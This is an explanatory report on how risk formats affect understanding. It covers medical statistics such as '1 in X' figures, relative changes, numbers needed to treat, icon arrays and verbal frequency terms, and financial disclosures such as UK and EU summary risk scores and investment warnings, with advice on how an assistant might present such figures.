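In a "1 in X" figure, a bigger X means a smaller risk. In this format, the invented tablet lowers the risk of a heart attack from about 1 in 12 to about 1 in 17. Few readers could work out from those figures that 2 fewer people in 100 have a heart attack. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people calculate differences more accurately from counts per 100 or per 1,000 than from "1 in X" figures.

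The "1 in X" format also makes risks seem bigger. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) review 22 findings on this effect. In 16 of them, people judged a risk as larger or felt more worried when they saw it as "1 in X". The other six found no effect. There is moderate or strong evidence that only three changes of presentation influence what people do or intend to do, and using "1 in X" is one of them. The other two are gain and loss framing, and adding anecdotes about people who had the outcome.

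Nobody has fully explained why the "1 in X" format makes risks seem larger. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, a 2024 study that found the same bias outside health, suggests that the "1" makes people think of a single identifiable person, which makes the risk more emotional. That can't fully explain the effect if it reverses for large probabilities, as it did in a 2025 study, *From numerical to empathy*. People who saw the "1 in X" format overestimated small probabilities by about 13 points and underestimated large ones by about 14. They may find the format hard to interpret and give an answer nearer the middle of the scale.

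Adding a picture helps somewhat. In one experiment in Ancker and colleagues' review, a grid of figures next to the number narrowed the gap between "1 in X" and ordinary counts. An assistant can avoid most of the problem by choosing another format, except when a risk, such as the tablet's 1 in 100 chance of muscle problems, is both a "1 in X" number and a count per 100. In that case, the assistant can at least give the heart attack risks out of 100 too, so that the reader has a common scale.

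*How is cervical cancer screening information communicated in UK websites?* (2019) nevertheless found that websites most often gave the chance of an abnormal result as "1 in X". An assistant that repeats a health website's wording may therefore use this format too.

### Relative changes and the pill scare

In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors, pharmacists, public health officials and the media that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots in the legs or lungs. Gigerenzer and colleagues report in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* that about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. The relative increase was 100%, while the absolute increase was 1 in 7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points.

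Many women stopped taking the pill. England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year, and unplanned births rose too. Pregnancy and abortion raise the risk of blood clots more than the newer pills did. We can't know how many women would have stopped if they had been told "1 extra woman in 7,000", because nobody received that version. But a woman who heard only that her risk had doubled couldn't tell how small it still was.

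Controlled experiments show that describing a benefit as a relative change affects what people intend to do. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 findings that compare a relative change with other ways of giving the same benefit, such as the risks before and after treatment. In 14 of them, people were more willing to act when they saw the relative change, either alone or with other figures. Akl and colleagues' review of statistical formats similarly found that relative changes were 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive than absolute changes, though people understood the two about equally well.

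Doctors respond to relative figures when they imagine their own treatment as well as when they prescribe. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes an experiment in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication to lower her risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. When told that the medication would lower this risk by 50% over ten years, 68% said they would take it, compared with only 18% when told that it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions fit a medicine that cuts the risk from 2% to 1%.

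The second description gives the baseline and the absolute change, but it isn't neutral either, because it switches from the people who die to the people who don't, and a one-point improvement looks trivial next to 98%. "About 2 in 100 people like you die of this within ten years, and 1 in 100 do with the medicine" gives the same facts without emphasizing the halving or making the benefit look trivial.

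Relative figures are useful for one task, choosing between treatments. Benda and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the more effective of two treatments more accurately from relative reductions than from absolute ones. This makes sense, since a 50% reduction is obviously larger than a 25% reduction if both apply to the same baseline. But people were worse at working out the absolute benefit from a relative figure than from the risks before and after treatment. An assistant comparing two tablets could use relative changes to say which works better, then absolute risks to help the person decide whether either is worth taking.

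### Number needed to treat

The number needed to treat seems like a good solution because it expresses an absolute effect as a single whole number. *Communicating study results to our patients* gives the example of surgery for a broken collarbone, which makes the bone 79% less likely to fail to heal. Surgeons have to operate on 9 people to prevent one such failure. These figures imply that about 14 in 100 broken collarbones fail to heal without surgery and about 3 in 100 with it.

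Readers find the number needed to treat confusing. In an experiment by Sheridan and colleagues, which Benda and colleagues review, people gave fewer correct answers when they saw this measure, whether alone or with other figures. Akl and colleagues found that people understood both absolute and relative risk changes better than the number needed to treat, by 0.42 and 0.73 standard deviations respectively.

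Part of the difficulty may be that a smaller number means a more effective treatment, so the scale runs backwards, as it does with "1 in X". People also can't work out their own risk from the number. Someone who hears that 50 people must take the invented tablet for ten years to prevent one heart attack might conclude that the other 49 will have heart attacks anyway, when most of them would never have had one.

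People are also less willing to accept a treatment when its benefit is given as a number needed to treat. Six of the seven findings in Benda and colleagues' review show weaker intentions with this format than with most others. The other formats might be encouraging too many people to accept treatment, so these findings don't show that the number needed to treat is misleading. But if people reject a treatment partly because they have misunderstood the number, the format has failed. A number needed to treat of 50 is clearer as "2 fewer people in 100".

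### Grids of small figures

An icon array is a grid of small shapes, usually 100, where each coloured shape stands for a person who has the outcome. Two arrays side by side can show the invented tablet's effect, with 8 coloured shapes in one and 6 in the other.

In three studies by one research team, people calculated differences between risks more accurately when the numbers came with an icon array or bar chart than when they saw numbers alone. Benda and colleagues rate this evidence as strong, but note that the benefit may be limited to people who are good at reading graphs. People remember a risk better when the icons in an array look like human figures than when they are plain blocks. In one experiment, people also estimated the risk more accurately when the coloured icons were grouped instead of scattered.

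The evidence is weaker on which format best helps people find a number on the page. Some experiments found that readers answered factual questions better with an icon array than with a table of numbers, and others found the reverse. Ancker and colleagues could not conclude which is better in general.

An icon array can also make a risk seem smaller. In seven findings, people thought a risk was smaller or worried about it less when they saw it as an icon array instead of a number, while five other findings showed no difference. Adding an array to a count such as "4 in 100" usually did not change people's impressions.

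The most important design choice in a risk graphic is whether to show the people who are unaffected. If 4 in 100 people get a side effect, some graphics show only those four. Readers judge the risk as larger when they see such graphics, and Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that they are also more willing to act to reduce it. Like a relative figure, these graphics show the effect without the group it comes from. A chatbot can print a simple icon array with text symbols, but it should include a symbol for each of the 100 people.

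Icon arrays that show everyone, both affected and unaffected, are not necessarily neutral. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that two such arrays side by side make people more willing to act than numbers alone do. The arrays may help people see a real benefit, or they may make a small benefit look more impressive. We can't tell which by measuring what people intend to do.

### What readers think "rare" means

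Package leaflets in the European Union use five terms for how often side effects occur. Each has an official range.

| Term | People affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more |
| Common | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Rare | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

Most readers don't know the definitions of terms such as "common" and "rare" and assume much higher risks. Knapp, Raynor and Berry tested this with 120 people taking statins in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (2004). People who read that constipation was a "common" side effect put its probability at 34% on average, while those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, the average estimate was 18% among people who read that it was "rare"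 and 2% among those who read the actual figure, 0.04%.

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and found that common verbal terms systematically led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. Ancker and colleagues also found strong evidence that the official European terms make side effects seem more likely or more worrying than the matching numbers do.

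Some of the error may come from how researchers measure it. They often ask how likely "you" are to get a side effect, as in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020), and some people may have reason to think their own risk is above average. The response scale can also be too coarse. The 2026 study of side-effect expectations used a scale of whole percentages for risks as low as 0.01%, so anyone who didn't answer zero overestimated a 0.01% risk at least a hundredfold. These problems might explain why people who see 0.04% answer 2%, but they can't explain why people who see "rare" answer 18%.

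People also disagree about what words like "rare" mean, as Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in their systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. A language model may use "rare" in yet another sense. If an assistant takes the word from a leaflet and leaves out the range it stands for, the reader can't tell what the official meaning is.

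Climate scientists have the same problem with words for high probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what such terms meant. People's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Readers of medicine leaflets may be making the same error, which shows up only as overestimation because nearly all side effects have low probabilities.

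Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations of probability terms were closer to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared beside the term. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found something similar in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, alone or with words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone and helped people distinguish low probabilities from high ones.

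It's less clear whether adding a word to the number helps. In one experiment in Ancker and colleagues' reviews, people were better at answering questions about a probability, or remembering it, when a word accompanied the number. In another, adding a word to a "1 in X" figure made the risk seem larger. An assistant should therefore always give the number, and before adding a word such as "rare", it should consider whether the word will worry the reader more than the number justifies.

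The range "Common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people" is accurate for a side effect that affects 2 people in 100, but it encourages readers to think of the top of the range. In one experiment, people were better at identifying a risk from a specific count than from an "up to" range. If the 2 in 100 figure is available, the assistant should give it.

### Readers who struggle with numbers

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. Simple formats don't always help people with low numeracy the most. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 342 college students test-result problems like the one above. Natural frequencies improved performance overall, but mainly among students who scored high on numeracy. Natural frequencies shorten the calculation, but the reader still has to know which counts to divide.

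This was a single study of students, and the Making Numbers Meaningful reviews don't show how far its findings generalise. The reviews didn't analyse results by numeracy because too few comparable experiments had reported them that way. Their conclusions describe average readers, so a format with strong evidence behind it could still fail the people who most need help.

Researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority have measured how comfortable people are with probabilities in financial decisions. In *Do consumers understand the risks associated with different ways of saving?*, Lührmann, Reiter and colleagues (2022) report that 73% of consumers could assign probabilities to future outcomes. Just over half of that group (52%) also showed a high degree of financial sophistication, so 38% of all consumers met both criteria.

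The survey asked 3,843 UK adults to imagine inheriting £100,000 and putting it into a savings account, local housing or the stock market. For the stock market, they had to divide 100% between seven possible results after a year, from a loss of 10% or more to a gain of more than 15%. They could also say that they really didn't understand how to answer, and 27% did. The 73% are the people who didn't choose that option.

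To count as highly sophisticated, people had to meet at least five of seven criteria. These included knowing whether the stock market had risen or fallen over the past year and recognising that shares could rise or fall over the next. So the 38% figure reflects both willingness to use probabilities and knowledge of financial markets. The survey doesn't show that 27% of adults can't understand a simple risk, because dividing 100% between seven outcomes is much harder than understanding "6 in 100", and the researchers acknowledge that some people may have struggled with the wording of the questions.

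The share of people who said they couldn't answer the probability questions varied widely between groups. It was 56% among people with no educational qualifications and 16% among those with higher education. It was 47% among people with poor digital skills or low confidence or knowledge in money matters, and 22% among everyone else. People who struggle with probabilities may get little from documents that set out several performance scenarios for an investment. They may also be the least able to afford a bad decision, since a third of those with low savings couldn't answer the questions, compared with 18% of other people.

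Benda and colleagues advise communicators to do the arithmetic for their readers whenever possible. An assistant can do this with the person's own figures. After a positive test, it could say, "Of every 98 people who get this result, about 9 have the disease and 89 don't."

Telling people how much a drug adds to a risk, rather than leaving them to work it out, can also change how they feel about the risk. In two experiments by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, people worried less about side effects when they saw the baseline risk and the number of extra cases than when they saw the total risks with and without the drug. For example, "10 in 100 people get this anyway, and the drug adds 3 more" is less alarming than "13 in 100 with the drug, 10 in 100 without it". The lower concern may be more appropriate, since the drug causes only 3 of the 13 cases.

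## What did regulators find when they tested summary risk indicators?

The risk of a heart attack can be given as a single probability, but an investment has many possible outcomes. A fund could end the year up 12%, down 3%, down 40% or anywhere in between, and more than a quarter of the UK adults in the Financial Conduct Authority's survey said they couldn't assign probabilities across a range like that. Regulators have therefore tried to reduce the range to a summary risk indicator, a single score on a fixed scale for how risky a product is.

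In the European Union, the summary risk indicator runs from 1 to 7 and appears in the Key Information Document, a short standard document for people buying funds, investment-linked insurance and similar products. The UK is replacing this system with a 1-to-10 scale. An assistant asked about a fund may reply with one of these scores, since they are easy to find and repeat.

### How price swings become a score

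Both scales start from volatility, a measure of how much an investment's returns vary from one period to the next. The FCA's *DISC 5 Risk and return information* (2026), a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, sets out the UK method. The company that runs a fund takes ten years of weekly prices, works out the return for each of the 520 weeks and calculates:

volatility = √[(52 ÷ 519) × the sum of (each week's return − the average weekly return)²]

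Annual volatility is the standard deviation of a fund's weekly returns, scaled up to a year. Suppose a share fund's weekly returns have a standard deviation of 2.1%. Its annual volatility is 2.1% × √52, or about 15.1%, which gives it a 6 on the UK scale.

| UK score | Annual volatility |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% to below 2% |
| 3 | 2% to below 5% |
| 4 | 5% to below 9% |
| 5 | 9% to below 12% |
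| 6 | 12% to below 16% |
| 7 | 16% to below 20% |
| 8 | 20% to below 30% |
| 9 | 30% to below 50% |
| 10 | 50% or more |

The bands have different widths, so the scores rank funds by volatility but don't measure how far apart they are. A fund that scores 6 could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 8 times as volatile as one that scores 3. The EU scale has fewer bands, and volatility of 12% to 20% scores 4 out of 7, unless doubts about the issuer's ability to pay raise the score. The invented fund would therefore score 6 in the UK and 4 in the EU, so an assistant that reports the score has to say which scale it comes from.

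Past prices are less help with a structured product, whose payout follows a formula. It might return all the money after five years unless a share index has fallen by half, for example. The company has to simulate the product's future at least 10,000 times, convert each payout into today's money and find the payout that 97.5% of the simulations beat. This is the value at risk (VaR), expressed here as a fraction of the sum invested. The company then works out how volatile an ordinary investment would have to be to have an equally bad result at the same point. The answer is the value-at-risk equivalent volatility (VEV):

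VEV = (√(3.842 − 2 × ln VaR) − 1.96) ÷ √T

Here ln is the natural logarithm and T is the recommended holding period in years. The formula comes from a standard model of share prices, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. The lowest 2.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below its centre, so an investment with volatility σ has ln VaR = −1.96σ√T − σ²T ÷ 2. Solving this for σ gives the VEV, and 3.842 is 1.96 squared.

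Suppose that in 2.5% of simulations, a five-year product pays back less than half the money invested. VaR is 0.5, and the VEV is (√(3.842 + 1.386) − 1.96) ÷ √5, or about 14.6%. This product is also rated 6.

### Pictures against sentences

The Association of British Insurers, an industry body, wanted to know whether a standard picture of risk would help customers enough to justify its cost. In *Helping Consumers Understand Investment Risk*, Driver, Chater and colleagues (2010) tested 29 document designs on 2,772 people in 2008 and 23 further options on 2,036 more in 2009. Each person read documents for five invented funds and ranked the funds by how well they suited five fictional investors, such as a 19-year-old graduate. The researchers compared these rankings with those of 16 financial advisers.

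One version rated the fund's overall risk in a sentence. Others used a picture, such as a pyramid, an energy label, a man bending under an increasingly heavy box, or a horizontal "thermometer" with an arrow pointing to the fund's level. Compared with the sentence, the best pictures raised the share of people who picked the most suitable fund by more than 20%, and the three worst raised it by 13%.

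These are relative changes from a low baseline. In 2008, people's first choices matched the advisers' about 28% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. A 20% improvement on 28% is less than 6 percentage points, so most people would still have picked a different fund from the one the advisers preferred.

The thermometer was the best design in 2008 and did well again in 2009, when a 7-point version proposed by European securities regulators did slightly better. The second result matters because only about 100 people read each design, and with 29 designs, one was likely to look good by chance.

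People who saw the same design for all five funds were 16% more likely to pick the right one than people who saw a different design for each. The second group did slightly worse than people who read plain text. An assistant makes the same mistake of mixing formats if it calls one fund "moderate risk" and rates another "5 out of 7", which can easily happen when the descriptions come from different websites.

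Fund names also affected readers' choices. Readers who saw misleading names, such as "Cautious Managed" for the riskiest fund, made worse choices even though the documents contained the correct figures.

Bar charts did badly, even though consumers often ask for more charts. When a bar chart replaced the table showing the chance of beating a deposit account, readers became 75% less likely to find the right answer. For the chance of losing money, they became up to 55% less likely to find it. Bar charts helped people calculate differences in the medical experiments, but those charts accompanied the numbers instead of replacing them. Tables didn't work very well either. Across all the designs in 2008, only 22% of people correctly reported the chance of beating a deposit account, even though they could look back at the document.

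In 2008, readers rated a fan chart, which shows a widening range of possible future values, as the most useful design, and it helped them rank the funds by likely return. But when Driver and colleagues added it to the pictorial scores in 2009, it didn't improve people's choices of fund.

### The least popular design worked best

The EU tested its own indicator before settling the details of the Key Information Document. For the European Commission's *Consumer testing study of the possible new format and content* (2015), the consultancy London Economics and the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in ten countries who made financial decisions for their households, and held focus groups in six of those countries.

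They first showed 6,954 people the risk section on its own, in one of three designs: a plain horizontal scale from 1 to 7, a vertical scale with letters like an energy label, or a set of separate scores for different types of risk. When people saw a single product, 74% of those shown the 7-point scale and 73% of those shown the energy label correctly judged whether its risk was high, medium or low, compared with 58% of those shown the separate scores.

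The energy label fell behind the 7-point scale when people had to say which of two products was riskier. They answered correctly 74% of the time with the 7-point scale, 66% with the energy label and 63% with the separate scores. The energy label's layout may not be the reason, because it also had only five levels. The 7-point scale also resembled the one already used in fund documents, which some readers may have known.

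Among people who saw only one design, 43% called the energy label easy to understand, against 36% for the 7-point scale. Focus groups were less keen on the label, and some participants thought it made products look "good" or "bad". Many also read red as a warning of danger. A riskier product can suit some investors, so the researchers kept the colours neutral. But the insurers' successful thermometer had run from blue to red. Colour may help people see how risky a product is but also discourage them from choosing it.

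In the next stage, the researchers put improved risk sections into complete documents. All four versions used a 7-point scale. 5,648 people read documents for products with a single investment option. The table gives results from the European Commission's full report. The last column shows how often people preferred a risk section when they saw it beside another.

| What the risk section contained | Picked the riskier of two products | Knew which product, if any, guaranteed their money back | Preferred this section |
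|---|---|---|---|
| Scale with wording that linked risk to reward | 59% | 38% | 24% |
| Plain scale | 61% | 43% | 18% |
| Scale with a graphic about capital protection | 53% | 40% | 23% |
| Scale with separate scores for types of risk | 52% | 30% | 28% |

People gave the most correct answers with the plain scale, the least popular format, and the fewest with the separate scores, the most popular. They may have liked having more information, as many in the focus groups said they did, without being able to use it. The complete documents also differed in how they showed performance and costs, so the risk section may not account for the whole gap.

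This matters for assistants because companies often train them on people's preferences between answers. If people prefer the fuller explanation of risk but learn more from the plain one, this training will favor the explanation they learn less from.

Separate scores had one advantage, in helping people compare the risk of default. When people saw the risk section on its own, 45% of those with separate scores could tell which product was more exposed to its manufacturer going bust, compared with 39% of those with the 7-point scale. But in the complete documents, a score for default risk seems to have confused readers, some of whom probably took "low risk" to mean "no risk". When a product's default risk was rated low, only 51% of people who saw the rating recognised that they could lose money if the manufacturer failed.

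The researchers recommended the plain 7-point scale, without an explicit link between risk and reward. The evidence against the link is weaker than the evidence against separate scores. Readers of the linked version were almost as good at picking the riskier product, and the two-point gap could easily be chance, but they were clearly worse at recognising a money-back guarantee. The link didn't noticeably help them judge returns, since 40% could say which product had the higher potential return, compared with 42% of those who saw the plain scale.

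### Readers who supply their own odds

Key Information Documents also describe performance scenarios, which are examples of what an investor might get back if things go well, badly or neither. The risk score doesn't show how likely each scenario is, and in some of the 2015 documents the scenarios didn't either. When the researchers asked readers of these documents which scenario was most likely, only about a quarter correctly answered that the document didn't make this clear. The rest assumed likelihoods that the document hadn't given.

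Other versions printed "1 in 10 chance of getting less than this" next to the negative scenario. About 67% of readers agreed that this meant a 10% probability of a worse result, but only 53% agreed that it meant a 9 in 10 chance of a better one, although the two statements are practically equivalent. 30% did not reject the statement that nothing worse than the negative scenario could happen. An assistant can give both figures so that readers don't have to work out the second: "In 1 case out of 10 you would get back less than £8,000, and in the other 9 you would get more."

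Five years later, the European Commission's *Consumer testing services* (2020) reported an online test with 7,684 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Some read the existing document, which gave scenarios without probabilities. Others read versions that stated the chance of doing worse than each scenario.

Stating the probabilities helped somewhat. The share of readers who correctly said how many times out of 100 an investment would beat its favourable scenario rose by 11 percentage points for insurance products, 9 for funds and 4 for structured products. Among people comparing two funds, the share who correctly answered whether either guaranteed their money back also rose, from 24% to 32%. But the researchers concluded that only a small group of consumers understood the probabilities, and suggested looking for other ways to word them.

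The extra understanding didn't change which product people chose. When two products were of the same type and one was objectively better, more than two-thirds of people picked the better one with every version of the document. Yet usually fewer than half could say which product had the less predictable returns or the higher expected return. People can apparently make a reasonable choice between two similar products without understanding much about either. That is reassuring for simple comparisons, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to invest at all.

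More detail sometimes led to worse choices. For insurance products, a version that showed three sets of past figures instead of two reduced the share of people who picked the better product by 4.5 percentage points, compared with the version that only added probabilities. For structured products, worked examples of the payout rules brought no clear benefit.

### When a document feels complicated

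CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator, studied how people react to complexity itself. In *Financial disclosure, risk perception and investment choices* (2015), Gentile, Linciano and colleagues showed 254 Italian investors information sheets for two structured bonds and two shares. The sheets described risk with a single score, a list of separate measures, "what if" scenarios, or the probabilities of different returns. The investors didn't know which products they were looking at, or that several sheets described the same one.

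People found the single score least complicated and the two kinds of scenario most complicated. The more complicated a sheet seemed, the riskier they thought the product was and the less they were willing to invest in it. Few noticed when two sheets described the same product.

People ranked the products by risk most accurately from the separate measures. They tended to overestimate the risk with "what if" scenarios and to underestimate it with probabilities. Gentile and colleagues left the single-score sheets out of the ranking task, so their result doesn't show whether separate measures work better than a single score. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the European Commission's finding that separate scores confuse people.

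Anyone designing an assistant should worry about the effect of complexity. Someone who turns down an investment because the explanation was hard to follow is reacting to the writing, not the risk. Simple writing could also make a dangerous product feel safe. Knowing more about finance didn't protect investors from misjudging risk, either. Those who knew more hesitated less when they judged risk, but less hesitation generally went with wrong rankings.

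### The UK's "risk and return" score

The UK's new rules cover "consumer composite investments", which include funds, structured products and other investments whose returns depend on underlying assets. About 12.5 million UK adults hold one. According to the FCA's *Supporting informed decision making* (2025), companies could start using the new product summaries on 6 April 2026 and must all do so by 8 June 2027. They can largely design the summaries themselves, but the score has to appear on a horizontal scale from 1 to 10.

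The score starts from volatility, but some products automatically get at least 9 because their past prices are missing or misleading. These include derivatives, venture capital trusts, products with a track record shorter than five years, and products that borrow enough to increase the risk significantly. Any product that can lose more than the customer put in gets a 10. A structured deposit, whose interest depends on something like a share index, starts at 1.

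Products that are hard to sell score one point higher, unless they already score 9 or 10. This would apply to a fund that keeps at least half its money in assets such as property, unless investors can regularly trade its shares on an exchange. Property funds often have low volatility because valuers estimate building prices only occasionally, so without an adjustment they can look safer than they are. The FCA had proposed an automatic 9 for such products, but reduced the penalty after companies objected. If volatility alone gives a property fund a 4, it now gets a 5, and a reader can't tell it from a slightly more volatile share fund that can be sold the next day.

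Companies also have to use judgement. They must raise a score that would lead people to underestimate the risk, and they may cautiously lower one that overstates it, for instance because the ten years included an extreme market upheaval. They must record their reasons for lowering a score. Two companies could still give different scores to very similar funds.

The number is called a "risk and return score" in the rules. Respondents to the FCA's consultation had asked for the score and its explanation to reflect potential returns as well as risks, and the FCA agreed. It wants to give people a balanced picture and not put them off investing by overemphasising what could go wrong. That is reasonable, since leaving money in a bank account for decades also has risks.

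But the new name goes against the European Commission's 2015 advice to avoid explicitly linking risk and reward. The FCA's summary of its decision gives the consultation responses as the reason for the change, and the consumer research it published alongside the rules was about costs. The 2010 and 2015 experiments don't settle the matter either, because none of the scales they tested had ten points. Researchers could easily test the name directly by showing people the same fund with either a "risk score" of 8 or a "risk and return score" of 8, and asking how much they expect it to earn.

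A more basic problem with the name is that the calculation contains no estimate of returns. The volatility formula subtracts the average return, so a fund that gained 7% a year and one that lost 2% a year would get the same score if their returns varied equally around those averages. Riskier investments tend to earn more over long periods, because few people would hold them otherwise, but this doesn't apply to every reason for a high score. A product that gets a 10 because customers can lose more than they invest doesn't necessarily offer the highest return on the market.

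### What a 6 leaves out

A score helps people rank products by risk. Someone who sees a 3 and a 6 on the same scale can tell which fund has been more volatile, and plain scales did better on this task than on any other in the experiments. Ranking gets harder when the scores are close. In the 2015 study, only 48% of people could say which product was riskier when the scores were 4 and 5, compared with about 60% for other pairs.

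The score doesn't give the probability of a loss. Suppose the invented share fund, with volatility of about 15%, earns 5% a year on average and its returns follow a bell curve. Ignoring compounding, it would lose money in about 37% of years. If it earned only 2% on average, it would lose money in about 45% of years, but its score would still be 6.

Summary risk indicators also leave out the time horizon. With an average return of 5%, the chance of having lost money falls from 37% after one year to about 15% after ten. In 2015, the researchers asked people to choose a product for someone who wanted low risk but might need the money back after a year. The product with the highest risk score was the most suitable because it could be sold at any time without a penalty. Only 25% of people chose it. When the investor could hold the product for the full recommended period, 49% chose correctly. The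 researchers suspected that people had relied on the risk level and had not considered the holding period.

The score also doesn't show how much someone could lose. In the worst 1 year in 40, the share fund would lose about 24% or more. The invented structured product also scores 6, but it has a 1 in 40 chance of losing more than half the money over five years. Its score depends only on the payout at that 1-in-40 point, so it would still be 6 if the very worst simulations paid back nothing. Some people in the 2015 focus groups noticed a similar problem when the highlighted number was in the middle of the scale but the text underneath warned that they could lose everything.

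An assistant can repeat the score and then add what it leaves out: "This fund scores 6 on the UK's 1-to-10 scale. If it earns 5% a year on average, you could expect to lose money in roughly 4 years out of 10, and in a very bad year you might lose a quarter of your money or more." The 5% is an assumption that doesn't come from the score, so the assistant should say where it came from.

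## Do stronger investment warnings inform people or deter them?

An advertisement has less room than a product summary, so it usually carries a risk warning instead of a score. A risk warning is a short statement that loss or harm is possible, usually without a probability. The standard UK warning is "Your capital is at risk", where "capital" means the money a person puts in. This is true of both a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies and a new cryptocurrency, so the warning doesn't help people compare their risks.

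UK researchers have tested two kinds of replacement for the usual investment warnings. The FCA tested blunter warnings for products where investors can easily lose all their money. Investment companies and their trade bodies tested gentler ones for ordinary shares and funds, because they think the usual warnings put people off investing. Both report that their wording works, but they define success differently.

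### A blunter warning for mini-bonds

A speculative mini-bond is a loan to a company that typically lends the money to others or invests it in property. Issuers often promise 8% a year or more, and investors can rarely get their money out early. The collapse of one issuer, London Capital & Finance, in January 2019 cost 11,625 investors an estimated £237 million. A year later, the FCA began requiring mini-bond advertisements to state "You could lose all of your money invested in this product" and to describe the product as much riskier than a savings account.

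*Choosing wisely* (Feddersen, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2020) tested this warning for the FCA on 1,627 people. In the first part, 954 of them chose between mock advertisements for mini-bonds, cryptocurrencies, other investments and several kinds of ISA, the UK's tax-free savings and investment accounts. One group saw a version of "Capital at risk" on every risky product, and the other saw the new warning. Everyone then answered a multiple-choice question about how much they could lose on each product.

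The published regression results imply that about 55% of people who saw the old warning knew they could lose everything they put into a mini-bond, compared with 87% of those who saw the new one. That is a large gain in objective comprehension, although the correct answer nearly repeated the warning's wording.

People seem to have learned what was in the warning and little else. The old mini-bond warning included "No FSCS", meaning that the Financial Services Compensation Scheme wouldn't cover losses. The new wording left this out, and the share of people who knew that losses weren't covered fell from about 88% to 76%.

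The new warning had little effect on what people chose. After accounting for advertised returns, Feddersen and colleagues found small falls in the popularity of cryptocurrencies and of stocks and shares ISAs, which usually hold much safer investments. For a product that people would otherwise choose half the time, the fall was about 6 percentage points for cryptocurrencies and 3 for ISAs. The estimated fall for mini-bonds was less than 2 points and was not significant. It was clearly smaller than the fall for cryptocurrencies, but the difference from ISAs may be due to chance.

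### What each kind of wording added

Two years later, the FCA ran a larger experiment to find out which features of a warning matter. In *Going beyond ‘capital at risk’*, Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022) showed 14,250 people two pages of a mock investment website. The first page always offered ordinary shares, with "Your capital is at risk" in small print. The second offered either crowdfunding (buying stakes in start-ups online) or cryptoassets such as Bitcoin.

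The warning on the second page varied. Some people saw the usual small print, and some saw the same words in larger text on a red background. Everyone else saw a large red warning with plain facts: "This is a high-risk investment. You could lose all your money." It added that investors were unlikely to be protected if something went wrong, and linked to a short explanation. Most versions put another sentence in front of these facts:

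- Loss wording: "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all your money."
- Gain wording: "Invest smart and diversify with lower-risk investments."
- Fear: it's "ok to be scared", because you can't control what happens to your money.
- Social information: only a small percentage of UK adults hold this investment.
- Lack of supervision (crypto only): the FCA doesn't usually regulate crypto activities.

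Participants answered six factual questions, rated each product's risk out of 10 and advised an imaginary friend on how much to invest. With the original small print, they got about 60% of the crowdfunding questions and 68% of the crypto questions right. The share giving a risk rating of 8 or more was 55% for crowdfunding and 71% for crypto. About 80% would have recommended investing something in crowdfunding, and 70% in crypto. The table shows how each warning changed these figures, in percentage points, with crowdfunding first and crypto second.

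| Warning | Correct answers | Rated risk 8 or more | Recommended it to a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger text only | +4 / +1* | +8 / +4* | −1* / −2* |
| Plain facts | +9 / +8 | +27 / +15 | −14 / −7 |
| Plain facts and loss wording | +9 / +8 | +25 / +17 | −15 / −10 |
| Plain facts and gain wording | +8 / +6 | +20 / +13 | −13 / −9 |
| Plain facts and fear | +7 / +8 | +23 / +13 | −16 / −9 |
| Plain facts and social information | +9 / +7 | +27 / +14 | −15 / −9 |
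| Plain facts and lack of supervision | not tested / +6 | not tested / +14 | not tested / −10 |

\* Not statistically significant.

The plain facts accounted for most of the improvement in comprehension. Larger text raised it slightly for crowdfunding and had no clear effect for crypto, perhaps because most people already thought crypto was risky. Adding the facts and the link raised comprehension by a further 5 points for crowdfunding and 7 for crypto.

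Adding loss wording then made almost no difference. Comprehension stayed within a point of the plain version for both products. Recommendations fell by about 1 more point for crowdfunding and 3 for crypto, but with roughly 950 people seeing each warning, differences that small could easily be chance. Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022), who include some of the same researchers, confirm in *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* that no single wording was best for understanding crowdfunding.

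This doesn't show that gain and loss framing has no effect on investors. The loss wording repeated a loss already stated in the plain facts ("You could lose all your money"), and the gain wording was advice to buy something else.

The gains were also larger than average on the two questions that the warning itself answered. For example, the share of people who knew they could lose everything in crypto rose from 65% to about 87% with the plain facts. Three other questions depended more on the linked explanation, and about half of the people who saw a link opened it. Those who didn't still did better on the questions that the warning answered but showed little consistent improvement on the rest. People who skip links may differ from those who open them, but an assistant shouldn't rely on a link to tell someone about an important risk.

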